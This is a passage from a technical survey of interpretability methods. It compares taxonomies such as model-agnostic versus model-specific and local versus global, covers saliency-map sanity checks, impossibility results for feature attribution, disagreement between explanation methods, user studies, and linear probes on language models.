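The current text, *Methods Overview*, arranges the distinctions as a tree. It first separates interpretability by design from post hoc methods. It divides only the post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, and only the model-agnostic ones into local and global. Reading regression coefficients is therefore no longer classified as either model-specific or model-agnostic, although the procedure has not changed.

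The tree is easier to follow, but some methods fit it badly. Molnar lists logistic regression as interpretable by design, but gives computing its odds ratios as an example of a post hoc, model-specific method. Each saliency map explains a single prediction, but saliency maps are not classed as local because the tree divides only model-agnostic methods into local and global. For models that are interpretable by design, Molnar asks instead whether a person can understand the entire model, parts of it, or only its individual predictions. A regression with hundreds of inputs may be too long to understand as a whole, but each coefficient still has a meaning.

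In 2020, Molnar and colleagues proposed a simpler division into components, sensitivity and surrogates. Regression coefficients and maximum activation analysis both fall under components. Molnar and colleagues note that studying components is always model-specific, which fits poorly with the common practice of training many kinds of model and keeping the best. A team that replaces a regression with a forest has to learn a new way to read the model.

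This division does not match the one between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Saliency maps are classed as sensitivity methods because they show how the output responds to the pixels, but they are model-specific because they use the network's gradients. Some surrogates are model-specific too, such as rules that an analyst extracts from a network's weights.

### Thirteen methods compared

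Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, also sort methods by how they use a model's structure. They say model-specific methods assume full access to that structure, but some need only gradients or the activations of one unit. The table therefore lists the access each method needs.

| Method | Access needed | Scope | Strength | Main weakness |
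|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients | Internals (the weights) | Global and local | Give the exact effect of changing one input | Can be unstable or misleading when inputs overlap |
| Sobol indices | Outputs only | Global | Separate interactions from single effects | Need many runs and independent inputs |
| Permutation importance | Outputs and correct answers | Global | Ranks inputs by how much the model relies on them | Creates unrealistic cases when inputs are correlated |
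| Partial dependence | Outputs only | Global | Shows the direction and shape of an effect | Averaging hides interactions |
| Individual curves | Outputs only | Local | Show what the model does if one input changes | Miss the effect of changing two inputs together |
| Accumulated local effects | Outputs only | Global | Cope better with correlated inputs | Lose that advantage with yes/no inputs |
| Saliency map | Gradients | Local | Covers every pixel in one backward pass | Describes only tiny changes |
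| TREPAN tree | Outputs only | Global | States decisions as rules | Can omit inputs that affect only the score |
| LIME | Outputs only | Local | Gives a short explanation in familiar units | Depends on the width of the neighbourhood |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Local | Gives credits that add up to the prediction | Does not show what a change would do |
| TreeSHAP | Internals (the trees) | Local | Is fast and has no sampling noise | Works only on tree-based models |
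| Most activating examples | Internals (one unit's activations) | Disputed | Show real inputs that a unit responds to | Reveal little about moderate activations |
| Generated images | Gradients | Disputed | Are not limited to an existing dataset | May not reflect how the network handles photographs |

Methods vary in how much access to a model they need. Schwalbe and Finzel therefore add a hybrid class for methods that use some of a model's intermediate outputs but not its full design, similar to the "eclectic" methods of the 1995 classification. Their example is DeepRED, which works backwards through a network and extracts a decision tree for each pair of adjacent layers.

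Maksymiuk and colleagues only partly share the view in *Transparent AI* that model-specific methods are more precise. They warn that model-agnostic explanations may be less accurate because they ignore the model's structure, but they expect model-specific explanations of complex models to be rough approximations too. In their account, only models that are readable by design have exact and complete explanations. The table contains exceptions to any ranking of these types by accuracy. An individual curve shows the model's real outputs without using its internals, while a generated image can mislead people about a network even though producing it requires gradients.

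### Methods that fit more than one class

Hall and colleagues classify maximum activation analysis as local, while Schwalbe and Finzel classify it as global. Hall and colleagues start from individual inputs. In their example, a good customer activates one set of neurons and a fraudulent customer activates another, which helps explain how the network treats those two people. Schwalbe and Finzel use the example of generated images, where researchers start from a neuron and look for what activates it across all possible inputs.

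Both approaches work on the loan-score model. If we start from the refused applicant, we find that this person activates no hidden units. We can also start from h and ask what activates it. The answer is global in the sense that it holds for all eight applicants, but it describes only one part of the model. Schwalbe and Finzel have a separate criterion for this, the object of explanation, which distinguishes how a model processes its inputs from how it represents them internally.

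"Sensitivity analysis" is harder to classify because writers use the term for different things. Hall and colleagues use it to mean a check on stability, while Maksymiuk and colleagues say it sometimes refers to individual curves. Molnar and colleagues apply "sensitivity" to a class of methods and warn readers not to confuse it with the engineering field of sensitivity analysis, though the two overlap. Some methods in the family are easier to classify. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier version of Schwalbe and Finzel's survey, calls partial dependence global and individual curves its local equivalent. Hall and colleagues add that partial dependence is global across cases but local across inputs, because one plot covers only one or two inputs.

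Two procedures can also share a name. Maksymiuk and colleagues list leave-one-covariate-out as a global method, and in the 2018 version the analyst retrains the model without one input. Hall and colleagues describe a local version in which the analyst scores a case, replaces one input with zero, its average or a missing-data marker, and scores the case again without retraining. The input whose replacement changes the score most is the most important for that case.

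The result can depend on the value used to replace each input. For the refused applicant, replacing inputs with zero changes the score by 2 for the job and by 0 for savings and payment record, because the record is already zero. Replacing them with their average of ½ changes the score by 1 for the job, 0 for savings and 2 for the payment record. The most important input is therefore the job when the replacement is zero and the payment record when it is the average. A reader who knows only that the method is local and model-agnostic would not know that the ranking can change in this way.

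Surrogate models are difficult to classify because fitting one is model-agnostic, but how to interpret it depends on the surrogate's form. Separating the two steps helps locate errors. An analyst can read a linear surrogate's weights correctly and still be wrong about the original model if the surrogate fits that model poorly.

Shapley values cause the opposite problem, since two procedures from different classes can give the same result. *Methods Overview* notes that the Shapley values for a linear regression can be calculated from its coefficients and the average inputs. Kernel SHAP would find the same values by querying the regression as a black box, if it lets unknown inputs vary independently. "Model-specific" therefore describes how an explanation was obtained, and a model-agnostic method may produce the same explanation.

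Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation method consistent if it gives the same explanation for models that compute the same function. They consider consistency important for model-agnostic methods, but say that people may want a model-specific method to depend on a model's design. Suppose we replace h, which has a weight of 4, with two identical hidden units that each have a weight of 2. Every score stays the same, and so does any explanation based only on scores, but maximum activation analysis would now find two units instead of one. An applicant has no reason to care about this difference, but an engineer who plans to delete one of the units does, because the combination of savings and a clean record would then add only 2 points instead of 4.

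### Søgaard's case against ten schemes

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten schemes and found all of them redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of the six differently. For example, most of them classified LIME as local, but one classified it as both local and global.

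He objects to "model-specific" because a method's label can change when the models in use change. If a method works on every model that people use today but not on every possible model, it's unclear which class it belongs to. A method that needs gradients may seem model-agnostic to a researcher who works only with neural networks, but not to a colleague who uses decision trees. The objection applies more to the label than to underlying facts, such as whether a method needs gradients. Those facts stay true whatever models are popular, which is a reason to record the access a method needs.

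Søgaard also finds the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods unclear, because "post hoc" has two meanings. It means after the prediction for methods that explain a single prediction, and after the model's own training for methods that train something new to describe the model. The second meaning does not always settle whether a method is post hoc. For example, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to find out what information a network's internal values contain. If they train it during the last round of the network's own training, it is neither clearly built in nor clearly added afterwards.

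Other criteria are redundant or mix different things. Model-agnostic methods are all post hoc, so a scheme that crosses model-agnostic and model-specific with post hoc and intrinsic has an empty category for intrinsic, model-agnostic methods. Molnar's current tree avoids this by dividing only the post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Some schemes put the part of a model under study, such as its hidden units, in the same list as the form of the explanation, such as rules, so an explanation can belong to two categories. LIME also fits two categories in Molnar's earlier scheme, because its output is both an interpretable model and a list of weights for the inputs.

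### Søgaard's replacement and the four families

Søgaard proposes two distinctions instead. A method is global if it fits parameters by minimising some error over a sample of data, and local if it does not. It is backward if it sends gradients or similar quantities back through the model, and forward if it does not. He designed the scheme for deep neural networks, but we can apply his definitions to all four families:

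| Method | Fits parameters to a sample? | Direction | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a linear model's coefficients | No | Forward | Local |
| Permutation importance and partial dependence | No | Forward | Local |
| Saliency map | No | Backward | Local |
| Tree or formula fitted to a model's outputs on a dataset | Yes | Forward | Global |
| LIME | Yes | Forward | Global |
| Shapley values averaged over all orders | No | Forward | Local |
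| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Forward | Global |
| Finding the photographs that most activate a unit | No | Forward | Local |
| Generating an image by gradient ascent | Unclear | Backward | Unclear |

Under this definition, the usual methods of sensitivity analysis are local because they involve no fitting. Partial dependence counts as a local method whose results the analyst has averaged. Søgaard accepts such averages and argues that any local method can characterise a whole model if applied to enough representative cases.

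His definition also identifies which methods can misrepresent a model. A method that fits parameters is unfaithful to the extent that the fit is poor. The other methods report correct quantities, though people can misread them. With the loan-score model, for example, the linear surrogate was wrong about the scores, while the refused applicant's individual curve for savings was accurate but easy to misread.

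Strangely, a coefficient counts as local under the new definition even though it applies to every case, because the developers fitted it when they trained the model and the analyst only reads it. That may be an unfair test, since Søgaard was writing about deep networks. A more serious problem is that Sobol indices also count as local, although Sobol′ called them global because they cover the whole range of the inputs. Anyone who adopted the new definition would have to remember a third meaning of the word.

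LIME is also hard to place in this scheme. Søgaard lists it as local, but it fits a linear formula to a sample of altered copies of one case, which meets his definition of global. Perhaps he does not count such copies as a sample, although his definition has no such exception. The classification matters because he says that local methods cannot be unfaithful, yet LIME's formula can predict the wrong score for the case it is explaining.

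Søgaard concludes from his definitions that methods in different classes cannot be equivalent. That may be true of the steps they follow, but their results can be the same. Shapley values, for example, can be computed by averaging over all feature orders, which involves no fitting, or by fitting a weighted regression, as Kernel SHAP does.

Generated images are unclear because gradient ascent adjusts pixels to maximise an activation, much as training adjusts parameters, but uses no sample of data. The scheme is more consistent than those it replaces in one respect, because it classifies methods by what they do and not by what people use them for. But people choosing a method usually start with the use they have in mind. For example, a bank that wants to explain one refusal would find LIME and Kernel SHAP under "global".

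### Speith's four ways of building a classification

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, looked at eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He found that their authors built classifications in four ways, each useful to different people:

- Some sort methods by how they work, such as by changing inputs or by using a model's structure. This suits researchers who develop new methods.
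- Some sort them by result, such as importance scores, surrogates or examples. This suits people who have to choose a method for an application and already know what kind of explanation its users need.
- Some use several separate distinctions, usually those between post hoc and by design, model-agnostic and model-specific, and local and global. This suits people who want an overview of the field.
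- Some mix these approaches. Speith recommends such schemes for newcomers because they cover many methods, but advises readers to treat them with caution.

The mixed schemes typically divide methods into four categories on the same level: explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith argues that LIME could belong to all four, although this arrangement suggests that each method belongs to only one. LIME builds a simpler model, scores the importance of inputs, can highlight parts of a picture and explains one prediction. Some mixed schemes also leave no room for model-specific methods that are visual or local, such as saliency maps, which are both.

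Some of the disagreements Speith found come from differences in vocabulary. "Simplification" and "surrogate", for example, mean much the same thing in these papers. Other disagreements are real. McDermid and colleagues put integrated gradients among gradient-based methods and DeepLIFT, another method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, among those that change the inputs. Samek and Müller did the reverse. Both labels are defensible for integrated gradients, because it uses changed inputs as well as gradients.

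Speith also reports intermediate classes proposed by Sokol and Flach. They put "cohort" explanations, which cover a group of cases, between local and global, and methods that work on one broad class of models between model-specific and model-agnostic. Cohort explanations are particularly useful when inputs interact. In the loan-score model, one statement for applicants with a clean payment record and another for those without would describe the effect of savings exactly, which the global average does not. Finding the groups is easy with three yes/no inputs but difficult with thirty.

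More classes also make a scheme harder to use. Sokol and Flach list more than 30 criteria, and Speith observes that such a list no longer gives readers an overview. He suggests a shorter combined scheme in which a method can belong to several categories, a searchable database of methods, and a series of questions to guide people to a suitable method. He also suggests adding fidelity as a criterion, because decisions with serious consequences need explanations that represent the model accurately.

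### Choosing with a rough scheme

Most of these objections are to the idea that every method has one correct place in a scheme. A scheme can still narrow the choice of method even if it doesn't give each one a single correct place. Suppose an outside auditor wants to explain one refusal by a bank's model, and can query the model but not look inside it. Of the 13 methods in the comparison table, eight need no access to the model's internals, and three of those eight are local: individual curves, LIME and Kernel SHAP.

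The two distinctions can't help the auditor choose among those three. If the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, an individual curve shows this directly. *Methods Overview* similarly recommends individual curves and counterfactual explanations (which describe a change that would produce a different result) for justifying predictions, because both show the model's own outputs. Molnar is more hesitant about LIME and SHAP when the stakes are high, since each adds something like a second model on top of the first.

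A scheme can also reveal gaps in the available tools. Maksymiuk and colleagues compared 27 R packages, recording whether each could measure the contributions of inputs, plot their effects or diagnose the model's errors, and whether it did so globally or locally. Nine packages could measure contributions at both levels, but only one offered local diagnostics, such as comparing the errors for similar cases with those for the whole dataset. The comparison did not need an exact boundary between local and global. Maksymiuk and colleagues say that both kinds of method are usually suitable when an analyst is interested in a group of cases.

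*Transparent AI*, published by researchers at Canada's Vector Institute in August 2025, presents the standard distinctions as a way for practitioners to choose tools. It recommends post hoc methods for audits and reviews of past decisions. In one of its examples, radiologists who treat stroke patients have only minutes, so a hospital may prefer a quick, partial explanation to a complete one that arrives late. The standard distinctions leave out such practical limits, so two methods classed as local and model-agnostic can still differ greatly in speed.

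*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes the standard distinctions but sorts its own methods by mechanism, into readable models, surrogates and feature attribution. The researchers wanted to specify which records developers must keep for somebody to interpret a model later. They expected methods with the same mechanism to need similar records, which would let them work out the requirements for one example and apply them to the rest of its group. For a simple linear regression, the records were the training and test data, the preparation steps and the final formula. The researchers used these records to reproduce the regression line in a spreadsheet. For counterfactual explanations, developers also had to save the selected input variables and the explanations themselves.

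## Tests of what the methods deliver, from 2018

From 2018, researchers tested more systematically whether interpretation methods work, since classifying a method does not show this. Some randomized a network's weights to see whether its explanations changed, or proved limits on what explanations can reveal. Others built datasets with known answers to test methods against, compared methods with each other, or measured whether explanations helped people make better decisions.

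### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing. So does the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed this resemblance and proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned:

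- In the parameter test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps for the same image before and after.
- In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

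If a map hardly changes, it cannot explain anything the network learned. The parameter test gave these results:

| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradient at a late layer, so it marks regions instead of pixels | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network | Map stayed the same |
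| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the maps of the previous two methods | Map stayed the same |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel values | Signs changed, outlines stayed |

The loan-score model shows why multiplying by the input preserves outlines. For the applicant with savings and a clean payment record but no job, the gradient is 2 for the job and 4 for each of the other inputs. Multiplying by the applicant's values gives 0, 4 and 4. If we replace the output weights 2 and 4 with −3 and 1, the gradient becomes −3, 1 and 1, and the product becomes 0, 1 and 1. The job gets 0 both times because its input value is 0, whatever its gradient. Black pixels around a white digit also have an input value of 0, so they get 0 too and the digit's outline stays visible.

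Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has been trained. They therefore built tasks with several objects. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs before training and only the espresso afterwards, so it passed. Their evidence consists of example maps, but a few are enough to show that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

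Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different kind of test reversed the ranking. They blurred the parts of an image that a map marked as important and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues explain the conflict partly by the way researchers compare maps. A common measure of similarity contains the factor

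(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Random noise has no covariance with anything, so this factor is close to 0. A map of pure noise would therefore do very well on the parameter test while explaining nothing. Gradients in these networks are noisy, which helps them to pass.

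Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. For the loan applicant with a job but neither savings nor a clean record, the hidden unit is off and small changes don't switch it on, so savings and payment record have a gradient of 0. Both gradients would still be 0 if we replaced the weight of 4 with any other number. A correct explanation therefore has to stay partly the same, which counts against it in the test.

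Researchers still use the parameter test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 images. When only the output layer was scrambled, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Scrambling the whole network lowered these figures to 0.18 and 0.26. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, although some of the 0.75 correlation may be legitimate because the lower layers were intact. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) and *Playing the network backward* (2026) also run the test and acknowledge its known shortcomings.

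*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the result of at least one of the two tests and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights. This seems the right use of the tests, since a map that stays the same when the weights are completely scrambled is useless for debugging that network, but a change in the map doesn't show that it was correct. The results supported the claim that the plain gradient depends on the model, and they showed that a map's neat appearance is not evidence of such dependence.

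### What attributions cannot reveal

An attribution method gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether anybody can work out from these numbers what the model would do if an input changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for some set of comparison cases.
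- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's number depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. To see the problem, suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. The Shapley value of income is then the applicant's score minus the average score, so an applicant who earns €30,000 and scores 5, when the average is 3, gets +2. A developer then changes the model so that the score falls with income between €29,000 and €31,000 instead of rising. The applicant still scores 5, and the developer adjusts the scores of much richer people to bring the average back to 3. The Shapley value is still +2, but earning slightly more would now lower the applicant's score.

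Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. A user who has only the attribution and wants to tell a rising model from a falling one therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and no way of reading the attribution guarantees a better combination.

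The theorem assumes that the input takes a continuous range of values, with some comparison cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built from units like h easily meet this second condition, but linear models do not. Attributions can still be wrong for simple models. For curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

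A worst-case theorem doesn't show how the methods do on networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded the output, and tested whether the attributions could predict two things. The first was whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, which matters to a refused applicant. The second was whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, which matters to someone checking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, which few people would ask about, so the results for tables are more relevant.

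The theorem does not affect direct testing. If a change in one input can never move the output by more than L times as much, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92 per cent. The number rises exponentially when several inputs can change together, to roughly 20,000 trials for ten inputs. An individual curve is a direct test of this kind, so sensitivity analysis keeps its main strength, which is showing what the model does on the cases tried. Shapley values still divide a prediction into parts that add up, and on a linear model they still reveal the weights. But SHAP users who read a positive value as advice to increase an input have no general justification for it.

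Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the question to more kinds of explanation. They start with all the models a user considers possible and remove those that disagree with the known prediction. An explanation is informative if it then narrows down how the remaining models could classify other cases. By this definition, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. This holds even if the user receives explanations for any finite number of cases.

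The same explanations become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, a user who knows only that the gradient at one point is 2 can't infer anything certain about the output half a unit away, because the function could turn sharply in between. If the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, the output must rise by between 0.875 and 1.125. Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for shallow trees. This supports part of Rudin's case for simple models, but developers of complex models could also publish a guarantee of smoothness along with the explanation.

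Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. For example, at the bank whose past applicants had savings if and only if they had a clean payment record, training might produce 2J + 4S one day and 2J + 4P the next. A ranking that reflects the model must put savings on top for 2J + 4S and the payment record on top for 2J + 4P. It could stay the same only by tying the two, which would leave them unordered. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

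Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to under 1 per cent and reports ties between interchangeable inputs. This should help a researcher studying the data, but a lender can't use it to explain a refusal, because the average describes all the retrained models and only one model refused the applicant. Another remedy is to credit inputs in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting inputs one by one can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that crediting groups can succeed.

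### Data with known answers

Researchers who generate their own data can decide which inputs carry information about the outcome, then check whether a method finds them. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues did this with a linear problem that included suppressors, which are inputs that help a model predict the outcome even though they are unrelated to it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that most of the methods it studied marked suppressors as important.

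We should expect this from methods that, like regression weights, describe the model. In the two-sensor predictor x₁ − x₂, the second sensor's gradient is −1, its Shapley value is the average of x₂ minus the observed x₂, and shuffling it makes the predictions worse.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) points out that the 2021 benchmark used only a linear problem and one kind of model, and did not compare the methods with random guesses. It therefore introduces non-linear image problems. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such benchmarks, describes two versions of the task, in which a model has to tell a T from an L, each made of four square blocks. The shape is added to a noisy background in one version and multiplied with it in the other. The correct explanation marks the shape. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels correlate, so pixels just outside the shape become suppressors. Methods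 highlighted these pixels too, and their scores fell.

In *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021) instead measured how closely explanations matched a reference based on Shapley values. Every method they examined fell short, and non-linear behaviour in the model reduced the match most. This result depends on the reference being sound, which Bilodeau and colleagues give reasons to doubt for some purposes. In another experiment with eight inputs, Smith and colleagues generated test cases that preserved the correlations in the data, and used the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Together, these changes brought the importance scores closer to those they got by removing each input and retraining. The method needs far more data as the number of inputs grows.

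For real images, an expert's judgement is often the closest available substitute for a known answer. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays in 2022, and all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. However, a radiologist marks where the disease is, and the network may have used something else. A map that correctly showed what the network used would then score badly.

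### How often methods disagree

Most users have no known answer to check an explanation against, so they run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the methods' numerical scores could not be compared with each other.

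Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that also have the same rank, and sign agreement only those that also have the same sign. For our refused applicant, the narrowest LIME-style formula gives 2 for the job, 0 for savings and 4 for the payment record, while the Shapley values are +1, +0.5 and −1.5. For the top two inputs, feature and rank agreement are both perfect, but sign agreement is only ½. The signs differ for the payment record, though neither explanation is wrong. It gets +4 because a clean record would add 4 points, and −1.5 because learning that the record is not clean lowers the expected score.

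The main experiment compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained to predict criminal-risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

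Some of this disagreement comes from methods measuring different things rather than from error. On the criminal-risk data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients. The first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by input values, so we would expect agreement within each pair but not between them. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, which fits the theory that simpler models are easier to explain.

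They then showed 25 people from universities and industry pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often said they chose a method because of its theory, how recent it was, or because its explanation matched their intuition. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient × input in 7.0 per cent. Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

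Later researchers have tried to use agreement between explanations. *XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME together and treats conflicts as reasons to investigate. It found that the three sometimes differ even in direction, and it warns that agreement does not prove a learned relationship is correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training. If that makes the model simpler, its explanations may become more reliable, but developers who train for agreement can no longer cite it as independent evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reverses the design of Krishna and colleagues by using SHAP throughout and comparing different models that make the same predictions.

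### Experiments with people

Regression coefficients are arguably the most readable kind of explanation, and in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether reading them helps. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same across conditions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

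In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw all eight coefficients were worst. The two-input group did not follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although on ordinary apartments most would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The first experiment included two unusual apartments to test whether people would catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment used prices closer to the national average and found the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected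 its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the difference between the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

The experiments involved laypeople and tested error detection on only two apartments, so the harm may not extend to experts. It is clearer that a short formula helps people predict a model's output, the strength its supporters claim most often. That doesn't mean people will know when to overrule the model.

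Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations of more complex models help people predict the models' behaviour. It compared LIME, anchors and three other methods on text and tabular data. LIME helped with tabular data, but most methods showed no clear benefit, and the explanations people rated highly were not reliably useful. The results therefore only partly supported the claim that LIME helps people. Support was similarly limited for images generated to activate a neuron strongly, which helped people less than ordinary photographs did.

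Smith and colleagues at Sandia studied explanations in cybersecurity, where a wrong decision can let an attack through. In an experiment on spam detection, explanations could lead people who were not security analysts to accept the model's mistakes, both false alarms and missed threats. The researchers also added explanations to the laboratory's own security system. Analysts there often used the model's outputs but rarely consulted the explanations, because they trusted their other tools more and had little incentive to use new ones. People who built and maintained the models found explanations more useful, mainly to check models for obvious biases. In interviews, staff were most interested in a tool that would let them probe the model themselves, for example by changing an input and watching the result.

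## The same methods on language models, from 2021

A large language model takes in text and calculates how likely every possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention copies information between positions in the text, and then a small network of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. The numbers a layer computes for a token are called internal activations. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 768 of them per token.

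A language model takes text of any length as input, so it has no fixed input variables like income or floor area. Researchers therefore had to adapt all four families of method.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a regression that uses a model's internal activations as its input variables. To find out whether a layer contains information about grammar, researchers run the model on many sentences, record the activations for each word and fit

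prediction = g(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and g turns the sum into a probability. If the probe can pick out the verbs in new sentences, the activations contain information about verbs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, because later layers may ignore it.

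A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for example, might always count as type 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For 45 parts of speech and the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, the results were:

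| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could learn almost any labelling, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

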